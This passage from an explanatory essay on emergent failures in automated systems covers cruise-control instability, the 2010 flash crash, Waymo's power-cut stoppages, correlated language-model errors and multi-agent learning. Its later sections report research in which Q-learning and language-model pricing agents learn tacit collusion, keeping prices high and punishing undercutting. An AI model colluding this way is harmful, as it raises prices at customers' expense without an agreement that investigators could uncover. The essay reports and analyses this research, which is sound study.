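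They then checked the result on the road, with seven identical cars following a leader at 50 mph on the shortest setting. The leader slowed by 6 mph. Each car braked harder than the one in front, and the last slowed by 25 mph. This took it below the minimum speed for its cruise control, so the system switched off and returned control to the driver. The disturbance grew by about 23% per car on average. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow by only 21 mph, so the calculations may understate the instability of the real cars.

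The fitted values help to explain the problem. Gunter and colleagues' model has two terms. One corrects the distance to the car ahead with strength k₁, and the other corrects the difference in speed with strength k₂. If the sensors had no delay, the same calculation as before would show that no ripple grows if and only if:

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

For the 14 settings, the left-hand side is between 0.3 and 0.9, so all of them would be unstable even with perfect sensors. The measured delays of 0.15 to 0.99 seconds add to the instability. Even the longest settings, with time gaps of around two seconds, fell well short of stability. A longer gap slowed the growth of disturbances in almost every model, but the controllers also responded too weakly to changes in the leader's speed.

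These results do not show that cruise control makes traffic worse, because Gunter and colleagues did not test human drivers under the same conditions. They caution that the commercial systems might still amplify disturbances less than people do. An unstable system can also reduce some disturbances, as Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, where they simulated lines of moderate length based on a 2015 luxury electric car. Whether a disturbance grows depends on its frequency, so a line can damp a quick tap on the brakes and amplify a slower change.

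### A car that damps waves

The Arizona experiment also showed that one well-designed car can smooth the motion of the other twenty. Once a wave had formed, Stern and colleagues changed how a single car drove and kept the other drivers' instructions the same. In Experiment A, software held the car as close as it safely could to a set speed near the average for the ring. The software let a gap open when the car in front sped up, so the automated car hardly had to brake when the car in front slowed again.

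Under the safety rule, if the two cars are moving at the same speed, the automated car keeps to its set speed at any distance above 6 metres, stops at 4.5 metres or less, and uses an intermediate speed in between. If it is closing on the car in front at 3 metres per second, those distances rise to 15 and 7.5 metres.

In Experiment B, a trained driver followed the same strategy in the same car without automation, using a target speed given by an outside observer. In Experiment C, software calculated the target speed from the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds. The table compares traffic during the wave with the best period under control.

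| | A: software, set speed | B: trained driver, set speed | C: software, own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of speeds (m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard braking (per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Cars per hour | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The trained driver's success shows that much of the benefit came from the strategy, which a person could carry out after some practice. The software in Experiment A reduced the spread of speeds by 81%, compared with the driver's 50%, but each was tested only once and the driver began with a milder wave. With automation, a manufacturer can put the strategy into every car it sells, without having to persuade millions of people to leave a gap.

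The software in Experiment A also depended on somebody choosing the right speed. At 7.5 metres per second, the automated car matched the average speed of the traffic and the wave almost disappeared. When the researchers raised the setting to 8 metres per second, the car went faster than the surrounding traffic, repeatedly had to slow down, and brought the wave back.

A ring is also an unusually favourable place to test this, because every driver is behind the automated car and nobody can overtake it. On a motorway, other drivers can change lanes into the gap it leaves in front.

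### The Nashville highway test

The CIRCLES consortium tested the idea on a real motorway in November 2022, with 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. It aimed to improve the energy efficiency of the traffic by at least 10%. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes five days of driving in the morning rush hour with several controllers, some based on mathematical models and others on AI. The cars combined their ordinary cruise control with estimates of the traffic further ahead, so they could respond to a slowdown before it reached the car in front.

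The road has an observation system, I-24 MOTION, with 276 cameras on 40 poles along 4.2 miles, which let researchers track the surrounding traffic as well as their own cars. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single car driving differently in one of four lanes reduced the oscillations in speed and the differences in speed between vehicles. This is good evidence that damping can work outside a closed track, with drivers who had no instructions and could change lanes. The result covers only one car and the traffic near it, so it does not establish how much energy 100 such cars would save on a whole road.

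The energy savings are harder to measure because the cameras record movement but not fuel use, so CIRCLES relied on models that estimate consumption from a vehicle's speed and acceleration. Any error in these models carries over into the estimated savings, so *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) tested them against real vehicles on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run in place.

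*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) used the same cameras to study how much pollution smoother traffic could avoid. It calculated more than 500,000 journeys by virtual cars through the recorded waves, with one car starting every four seconds, and excluded holidays and days with major disruptions. This gives a much broader sample of waves than five mornings could. But it estimates a potential benefit, not what the 100 cars achieved, and recorded traffic cannot react to a smoother car as real drivers would.

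### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs also respond to one another with a delay, but it can be a fraction of a second. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length.

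At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The market was already volatile, and there were fewer buyers than usual. The company used a program set to match 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts at first, but such firms hold few contracts for long. Kirilenko and colleagues calculate that the fast traders and the slower market makers together never held a net total of more than 6,000 contracts. They had to resell the rest, and each resale added to the trading volume. Because the program tied its own sales to that volume, this created a feedback loop.

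A simplified calculation shows when such a loop keeps growing. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands n times within a minute. That adds n contracts to the volume, so the program sells 0.09n more in the next minute. If n is 5, each round of extra sales is less than half the size of the last, and the extra sales soon die out. If n is above about 11, each round is larger than the last. As in the line of cars, the disturbance grows if each response is larger than the disturbance that caused it.

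In the 13 minutes to 2:45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts. By then, buy orders had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The fall in prices spread to shares because traders who bought cheap E-minis sold the matching shares at the same time to make a profit. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if a price drops below a certain level, so falling prices triggered further sales. In the 20 minutes after 2:40 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier levels.

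*Dynamic Coupling and Market Instability* (2020) examines this kind of instability mathematically and treats it as unintended emergent behaviour. It argues that a feedback loop between trading programs can go unnoticed for a long time and do harm only once it becomes strong enough. Years of normal trading are therefore weak evidence that a market has no such loop.

### The dispute over the cause

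The official report identified the fund's selling program as the trigger. Nanex, a company that sells market data, disagreed. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) summarises Nanex's analysis, which found that the program never traded aggressively and made most of its sales after the market had reached its lowest point. The second claim weakens the official account less than it seems to. By the regulators' own figures, the program still had 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts to sell at 2:45 p.m., but it had already sold 35,000 into a falling market.

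The first claim conflicts with later research. Kirilenko and colleagues cite work by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen suggest a different weakness. Traders who buy in one market and sell in another normally keep prices in line and bring in buyers from elsewhere. If that link between markets broke, the fund was selling only to the limited number of buyers in a single market. They describe their evidence as suggestive.

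In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, with placing large E-mini orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. His orders may also have contributed to the crash, but his guilty plea does not establish how much they affected prices.

Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade and found that the fastest traders traded in their usual way as prices fell. On that day and the three before it, they tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell. The relationship between the slower market makers' holdings and prices did change. The fastest traders' ordinary behaviour was therefore part of the crash, and an inspection of their programs the day before would have found nothing unusual. This finding supports the official account but isn't independent of it, because the regulators based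 part of their narrative on an early version of the paper, and its authors had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

The disagreement is mainly about what started the fall and how much each participant contributed. An emergent failure may not have a single cause. The fund's large selling program and the shortage of buyers might each have done little harm without the other.

### Longer gaps, shared signals and rate limits

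The simplest way to stop a ripple growing is to leave more room, but in traffic this reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If each car takes up 7 metres of road when stationary, a lane moving at 90 km/h can carry about 2,800 cars an hour with one-second gaps but only 1,600 with two-second gaps. Using a few cars to damp the ripple looks better than making every driver keep the longer gap, since the number of cars per hour rose by 14% in Experiment A and fell by only 2.5% in Experiment C.

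Cars can follow each other more closely if they share signals by radio. Without a radio link, the tenth follower responds to the leader's braking only when the ninth slows down, after nine other controllers have altered the disturbance. A link can send the leader's signal to all ten at once. Gunter and colleagues cite experiments in which connected cruise control achieved string stability, in one case with human drivers in the same traffic. The cars they tested had no such link. A line that relies on a link needs a safe way to widen its gaps if the signal fails.

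A rate limit restricts how much a machine can do in a given time. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the fund's program sold nearly 2,700 contracts a minute. A fixed limit of 1,000 a minute would have reduced its sales over those 13 minutes from 35,000 to 13,000. More importantly, once the program reached the limit, higher trading volume could not have made it sell faster, which would have broken the loop that ran through its own rule. Nobody can say whether the limit would have prevented the crash, and slower selling would have left the fund carrying its risk for longer.

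Rate limits can do harm when a machine has to respond quickly. Limiting how fast a car's controller can change speed adds to its lag, and a longer lag requires a longer gap to the car ahead. Designers need to know whether a system is unstable because it does too much or because it responds too late, since a rate limit would help with the first problem but worsen the second.

### Trading halts

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, had an automatic halt on the day of the crash. It was designed for chains of stop-loss orders, in which each sale pushes the price low enough to trigger the next. If the chain would move the price of the E-mini by more than six index points, about half a per cent at the time, trading stops for five seconds, though traders can still place, change and cancel orders. The exchange then restarts the market with an auction like the one that opens each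 day.

The halt began at 2:45:28 p.m. When trading resumed five seconds later, the price stabilised and soon began to recover. The halt interrupted the chain of sales and gave buyers time to place orders before anybody could trade at an even lower price, and the timing suggests that this helped. But this is a single event, with no comparison to the same market without a halt. A halt like this begins only after an extreme fall, when prices may be about to recover anyway.

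Individual shares offer a partial comparison. They had no common halt across the exchanges, and many continued to fall after the E-mini had begun to recover. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* reports the SEC chairman's view that the disruption "was exacerbated by disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges". A halt on one exchange can move the selling to another. Regulators responded with a halt for individual shares that applied across all US markets. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), it stopped trading in a share for five minutes if the price had moved by 10% in the previous five minutes.

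It is uncertain how long a trading halt should last. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second halt had worked well on the day, but that it might be too short after major news. Programs can send new orders within five seconds, but a person can hardly work out why prices are falling in that time. A longer halt gives people time to think, but it also stops anyone who urgently needs to trade from doing so, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts.

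Halts also depend on the system having a safe way to stop. A market can close for five minutes without injuring anyone, but a line of cars at 50 mph cannot halt that safely. When the cruise control switched off in the last car of Gunter and colleagues' test, the driver had to take over in the middle of the disturbance.

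## Identical systems that fail together

Correlated failure occurs when several systems fail at once because they share a design, a model, data or a trigger. The eight F-22s that lost their computers over the Pacific, for example, ran the same software and crossed the same date line. In the cruise-control test, by contrast, the disturbance passed through every car in front before it reached the last one. A disturbance like that takes time to travel, and one well-designed car in the line can damp it. A shared trigger reaches every copy directly, so isolating the copies from each other does not stop it.

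Many copies failing at once can also do harm that a single failure cannot. A delivery robot that stops in a corridor and calls for help is a nuisance for a minute or two. If two hundred stop at once, they block the corridors, and the people who answer the calls fall behind, so the corridors stay blocked for longer.

### How correlation affects staffing

Suppose a company runs N driverless cars, and at any moment each car has a probability p of needing help from a person. Count a car as 1 if it needs help and 0 if it does not. Each car's count then has a variance of p(1 − p). If the correlation between any two cars is ρ, each pair has a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of the N variances plus twice the covariance of each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs:

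Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If 1,000 cars each have a 1% chance of needing help, an average of 10 will need it, whatever the correlation ρ between each pair of cars. If the cars are independent, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is 3.1 cars, so 20 helpers are enough more than 99.8% of the time. If ρ is 0.05, the standard deviation rises to 22.5 cars.

With a correlation of 0.05, when one car needs help, the chance that a particular other car also does is only about 6%, instead of 1%. The effect on the whole fleet is much larger, because the variance formula multiplies the correlation by 999. Even a correlation of 0.001 would double the variance in a fleet of this size.

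The company cannot rely on hiring enough helpers to cover a few standard deviations, because ρ does not determine how many cars need help at the worst moments. In the table, all three fleets have the same mean, and the last two have the same correlation of 0.05. The cars in those two fleets share a trigger, such as a power cut, that raises every car's chance of needing help.

| | Cars needing help at ordinary times | Cars needing help during the trigger | Standard deviation |
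|---|---|---|---|
| No shared trigger | 10 | – | 3.1 |
| Trigger active 1% of the time | 8 | 231 | 22.5 |
| Trigger active 0.1% of the time | 9 | 713 | 22.5 |

Normally, the fleets with a trigger need slightly less help than the fleet without one, so 20 helpers seem ample. But when 231 cars call at once, 20 helpers need nearly 12 minutes to answer them all if each call takes a minute. By then, some cars will have reached another dark junction and called again. Hiring 231 helpers would leave almost all of them idle 99% of the time.

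This kind of staffing normally gets easier as a fleet grows. If the cars are independent, the standard deviation falls from 31% of the mean in a fleet of 1,000 to 10% in a fleet of 10,000. But if the correlation between cars is 0.05, the standard deviation is more than twice the mean at both sizes.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests. Answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.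 Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo's Bay Area fleet had only a little over 800 cars, according to Jacobs' *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, so many of them probably stopped more than once, although some accounts describe the stoppages as more than 1,500 stranded cars.

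The remote workers advise the cars but do not drive them. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Waymo had about 70 of these workers on duty worldwide at any time, for some 3,000 cars. One worker for every 43 cars is plenty if few cars ask for help at once. But if 800 cars in one city asked together, each worker would have about 11 cars to help, even if all 70 helped only that city.

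A second queue formed on Waymo's line for first responders, where one 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo suspended its service, and people had to retrieve its cars by hand at least 63 times.

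The streets would have jammed anyway, because police had to direct traffic at major junctions. Nobody has worked out how much of the delay the Waymo cars caused, and the company declined to tell the city how long they had blocked traffic. But unlike the human drivers in the same jam, the Waymo cars needed permission from a shared help desk to cross a junction. This was a weakness of the fleet, even though every car was following a cautious rule.

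Waymo responded by updating the software across its fleet to give the cars information about regional outages, so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also told the city that it had improved staffing for major incidents and begun prioritising requests, but it would not say how many people it had added. California law now requires operators to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds.

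The software update dealt with only one trigger. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in the city in November 2026 and caused traffic jams. Five days later, the company withdrew its entire San Francisco service ahead of more storms, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Withdrawing the service keeps the cars from blocking streets, but passengers still lose all of them at once.

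### Correlated errors in language models

Cars from one company share their software by design. Language models come from many companies, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong, because two good models will often agree simply by being right. In a set of 71 models, where each question had three wrong answers, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

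Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike. Some of the agreement could come from the questions, since any model may choose a wrong answer that looks plausible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* allows a rough comparison with people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The variance formula shows what this costs. If N forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

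N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1. Adding more forecasters cannot raise the total above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so the limit is 1.3 for the models and 5 for the people. However, the figure for people comes from a range reported in earlier research, which may have used different questions. Unforeseeable events also raise the correlation for both people and models, because they make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

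Choosing models from different families may help only a little. Among 17 models that interpret images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between the two when small models estimated quantities. A group vote can even be less accurate than the group's best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

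Average correlations can also understate the chance that every model fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including several of the strongest available. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. The fleets in the staffing table likewise have identical correlations but very different worst moments. Seventeen problems is a small sample, however, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure of all 67 models.

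These tests involved no interaction between models, but the same errors matter when models work together or make decisions about the same people. Kim and colleagues found that a model that grades others gives weaker models too much credit, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. They also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random from 20, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but an employer could not tell from its own interview list that the same people were missing from everyone else's.

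### Programs written separately

One remedy is to build the same function several times in different ways. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. This improves reliability most if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the main test of whether they do.

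Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 tests. They then ran every program on the same million random cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened in fewer than 130 cases.

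About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The shared faults appeared at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so people who work separately go wrong in the same places. Or testing may have already removed more of the faults that only one person made.

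Their counts also show that diversity still improved reliability. An average program failed about 700 times in a million cases. A majority vote among three programs picked at random fails whenever two or more of them fail. It would have failed about 37 times in a million, making it 19 times as reliable as the average program. If failures had been independent, it would have failed about once in a million. Knight and Leveson warned against concluding that the method does not work. Their programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and all solved the same problem.

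This experiment measured human mistakes, so it is also evidence that different people do not necessarily judge independently. Even so, the 27 people produced a variety of faults, while 27 copies of one program would have failed on exactly the same cases.

When lives depend on a system, an engineer who relies on diversity also has to know how often the versions will fail together, but such failures should be so rare that no practical amount of testing could measure their frequency. Butler and Finelli therefore argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently at such high levels of reliability. Asking several language models to write the versions would not be enough to prevent shared failures. When Chen tested models on programming problems by running their code, all the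 models in the pool failed on the same 7.9% of the problems.

### Staggered updates and fallbacks

A company can install new software in part of the fleet first, so that a new fault affects only some of the cars. This would not have prevented the trouble in San Francisco, because the confirmation rule dated from Waymo's early days and was already in use across the fleet. Keeping two versions in service permanently would add some variety, but engineers would have to test each version and how the two behave together.

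A fallback that needs no human can prevent the queue from forming. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car waiting for remote help should either keep moving safely or reach a "minimal risk condition", the state a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. A car that pauses in a traffic lane does neither. Smith wants the engineering standard for automated driving to set a minimum for this condition. In the staffing example, if nine out of ten cars could park or proceed safely without help, a power cut would produce about 23 calls instead of 231. Twenty helpers could answer those in little more than a minute.

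The cars also share the same fallback. If 200 cars pull over at the same time, they need 200 parking spaces in the same few streets. Cars that cross dark junctions without requesting confirmation avoid the queue, but they lose a check that might have caught a mistake, and any error in the new rule is present in every car. Engineers therefore need to simulate the whole fleet using the fallback at once.

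Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for major failures. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist, wants regulators to demand proof that a fleet could cope with an earthquake (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Extra remote staff would help with a long queue of calls from the cars, but an earthquake could bring down the mobile network as well as the power, leaving the cars unable to reach them.

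## Groups of learning agents

The language models that gave the same wrong answers did not communicate with each other. When agents can react to one another and remember the results, they may settle into strategies that nobody specified. This can happen with programs that set prices for competing firms and with agents that developers have combined into a team.

### How pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

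Suppose two firms sell similar products, and each lets a program set its price. If the programs compete, each can win customers by undercutting the other, which keeps prices low. If both keep their prices high, the firms earn more at their customers' expense. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements between firms, so it is poorly suited to programs that keep prices high without such an agreement.

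*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed in simulations that fairly simple pricing programs can learn to collude. The programs could not communicate, had no prior information about the market, and were not instructed to cooperate. They used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation.

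Each program could charge 15 different prices, ranging from below the competitive level to above what a monopolist would charge. The situation was the pair of prices that the two firms had charged in the previous period, which gave 15 × 15 = 225 situations. The program therefore kept a table with 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 values. Each value was an estimate of the firm's profits from then on if it charged that price in that situation, with later profits counting for less. In every period, the program did the following:

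1. It found the row for the previous period's prices.
2. It charged the price with the highest value in that row or, with a probability that shrank over time, a random price.
3. It recorded its profit and the new pair of prices.
4. It updated the value of the price it had just charged.

The update used this formula:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × highest value in the new row)

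The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and δ sets how much future profits count. If α is 0.15, the old value is 100, and the last bracket comes to 120, then the new value is 103.

Because the formula includes the value of the new row, a program can learn that undercutting loses money overall even when it raises profit at first. Suppose two firms each earn $10 a day at high prices. One undercuts the other and earns $14 that day. The rival responds with low prices, and both earn $8 a day for five days before prices recover. The first firm has gained $4 and lost $10. After several such episodes, the low-price rows of its table hold low values, which reduce the value of undercutting. The rival's program learns its response using the same formula.

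For each combination of settings, Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, and almost all of them ended with both programs' strategies unchanged for 100,000 periods. They then measured how far profits had risen above the competitive level:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. If a firm would earn $100 under competition and $150 with the two firms acting as a monopoly, a gain of 85% means it earns $142.50.

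High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs may have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. An earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak raised this doubt, because its programs without memory, which could not punish a rival's past actions, restricted output even more than those with memory.

After training, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. If both programs had been charging 1.78, the rival lowered its price by about 13% in the next period. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money overall. The researchers also ran programs that had no memory and programs that gave little weight to future profits, and both kinds ended up charging close to competitive prices. These controls are strong evidence that the high prices came from the way the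 programs reacted to each other. A tester who ran one program against a fixed price would not have seen this behaviour.

Whether the behaviour is undesired depends on what one counts as the system. Each program raises its owner's profits, as intended, and the harm appears only in the market as a whole.

### Objections about realism

The most obvious objection is that Q-learning is slow. With settings in the middle of the range, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That is about 590 days for a firm that changes its price once a minute, and more than 2,300 years for one that changes it daily. Learning takes this long because each update changes only one of the 3,375 values, and the correct values keep changing while the rival is still trying random prices. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that prices start to rise long before the programs settle.

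Competitors might also exploit such a program. After training in the main experiment, switching to the best possible response would have raised a program's profits by only 0.2% on average, so a clever rival would have had little to gain. This figure does not cover the long training period, when the program is still charging random prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that later research found these algorithms easy for competitors to exploit.

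Real markets are also more complex than the simulation. When Calvano and colleagues let one firm enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60%. When demand varied randomly, it stayed between 70% and 80%. Adding firms reduced it from 85% with two to 64% with three and 56% with four. Early laboratory experiments with people found tacit collusion often among two sellers, rarely among three and almost never among four or more. In some later experiments, however, three or four people coordinated about as well as the algorithms, so the experiments give mixed support to the claim that machines are more prone to tacit collusion than people.

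Evidence of coordination among real firms is suggestive at best. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But markups could also grow without coordination, because the software is better at judging what customers will pay.

### Pricing agents built on language models

Language models avoid the two practical objections to Q-learning. They don't need long training in the market, because they have already learned from huge amounts of text, and they can cope with many different environments. Fish and colleagues put language models in the same kind of simulated market. Each firm had its own agent, instructed in plain language to maximise long-term profit. After every period, each agent saw all the prices and the demand for its own product. The instructions did not mention retaliation or price wars,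 or that the competitor was also a machine.

The agents quickly and consistently reached prices well above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues then compared two sets of instructions that differed only in the last few lines of the opening paragraph. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could increase the quantity sold. Prices exceeded the competitive level in both cases, but the first version brought profits close to monopoly levels. A manager writing either version would have had no reason to expect this difference.

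The agents also wrote out their reasoning before choosing a price, and in the high-price version they wrote more about avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues tested whether this reasoning helped cause the high prices or was only a by-product of them. They reset a simulation to an earlier point, replaced the agent's reasoning with a passage from another session that recommended avoiding a price war, and let the simulation continue. Prices rose substantially. This test, which researchers could not run on a human manager, gives better evidence of cause than a correlation does.

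The August 2026 version of the paper found the same behaviour with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those available for the first version. The behaviour also persisted when the two firms used different pricing algorithms instead of identical copies. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to supply, and they divided the market between themselves.

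Human managers may do something similar. Fish and colleagues describe research by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut competitors and earned less. So the behaviour may come from competent reasoning about long-term profit, whether by people or machines. But machines can do it in many markets at once and without a conversation that an investigator could later uncover.

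### Conventions and collective bias

Agents can also develop shared habits even when no particular habit benefits them more than another. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with a naming game. Most runs had 24 agents, all using the same language model. In each round, two randomly picked agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both scores went up if the letters matched and down if they didn't. Each agent could remember its last five interactions but was not told it belonged to a larger group.

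Every group eventually agreed on one letter. With three of the four models, this took no more than 15 rounds, and groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. The groups therefore developed an unwritten norm, which robots with fixed rules usually lack. People in similar experiments also develop such norms.

The groups also favoured some letters over others. With two of the models, each agent preferred those letters from the start. With the other two, Llama-2-70b-Chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agents' first choices showed no significant preference, but the groups still tended to settle on particular letters.

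Ashery and colleagues traced the cause by reducing the list to two letters, which were M and Q in the example they report in detail. An agent with no memory chose between them about equally. After a success it almost always kept the same letter, and after a failure it almost always switched. The preference appeared in the third interaction. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, but an agent that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. An agent with no preference would return to its first letter equally often in both cases. M therefore had a small advantage in some histories, and every further success with M gave more agents a reason to repeat it.

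A tester could therefore have found this bias in a single agent, but only by giving it a suitable history. With two letters and five remembered interactions, there are 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 possible full memories, which a computer can check. With ten letters, there are 100<sup>5</sup>, or ten billion. A standard bias test asks a model a question with no history, so it covers none of these memories.

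A small group can also overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. Once there were enough of these agents, all the others switched. Replacing the weaker letter took fewer of them than replacing the stronger one. In experiments with people, the threshold was about a quarter of the group.

The choice of a letter is harmless, but the same process could cause harm if, for example, purchasing agents from many hospitals all came to order from one supplier, which then ran out. Nobody has shown that this process occurs outside a laboratory game, where the agents' only goal was to match each other's choices.

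### Why agent teams fail

Developers often divide a large job among several language-model agents. One may plan a piece of software, for example, while another writes it and a third tests it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 200 tasks across seven popular frameworks for building such teams. Human experts read 150 logs and identified 14 kinds of failure. They agreed well on how to label the failures, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then helped to label more than 1,600 logs.

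| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | The task, the roles or the structure of the team are badly specified |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Messages break down, or agents work towards conflicting goals |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Nobody checks the output, or the check is inadequate |

The categories of failure overlap, so interaction may contribute to more than the one third or so of failures that come from it on a simple reading. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the chain produced a confident answer. Under Cemri and colleagues' scheme this counts as a failure to check, but it is also an interaction, because the confidence came from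 each agent relying on the one before. In another case from the 2026 paper, one agent had the right answer and gave it up after its peers criticised it.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models alone will not prevent all these failures, because an organisation of sophisticated individuals can still fail if its structure is flawed. This resembles Perrow's argument about normal accidents, with agents in place of staff.

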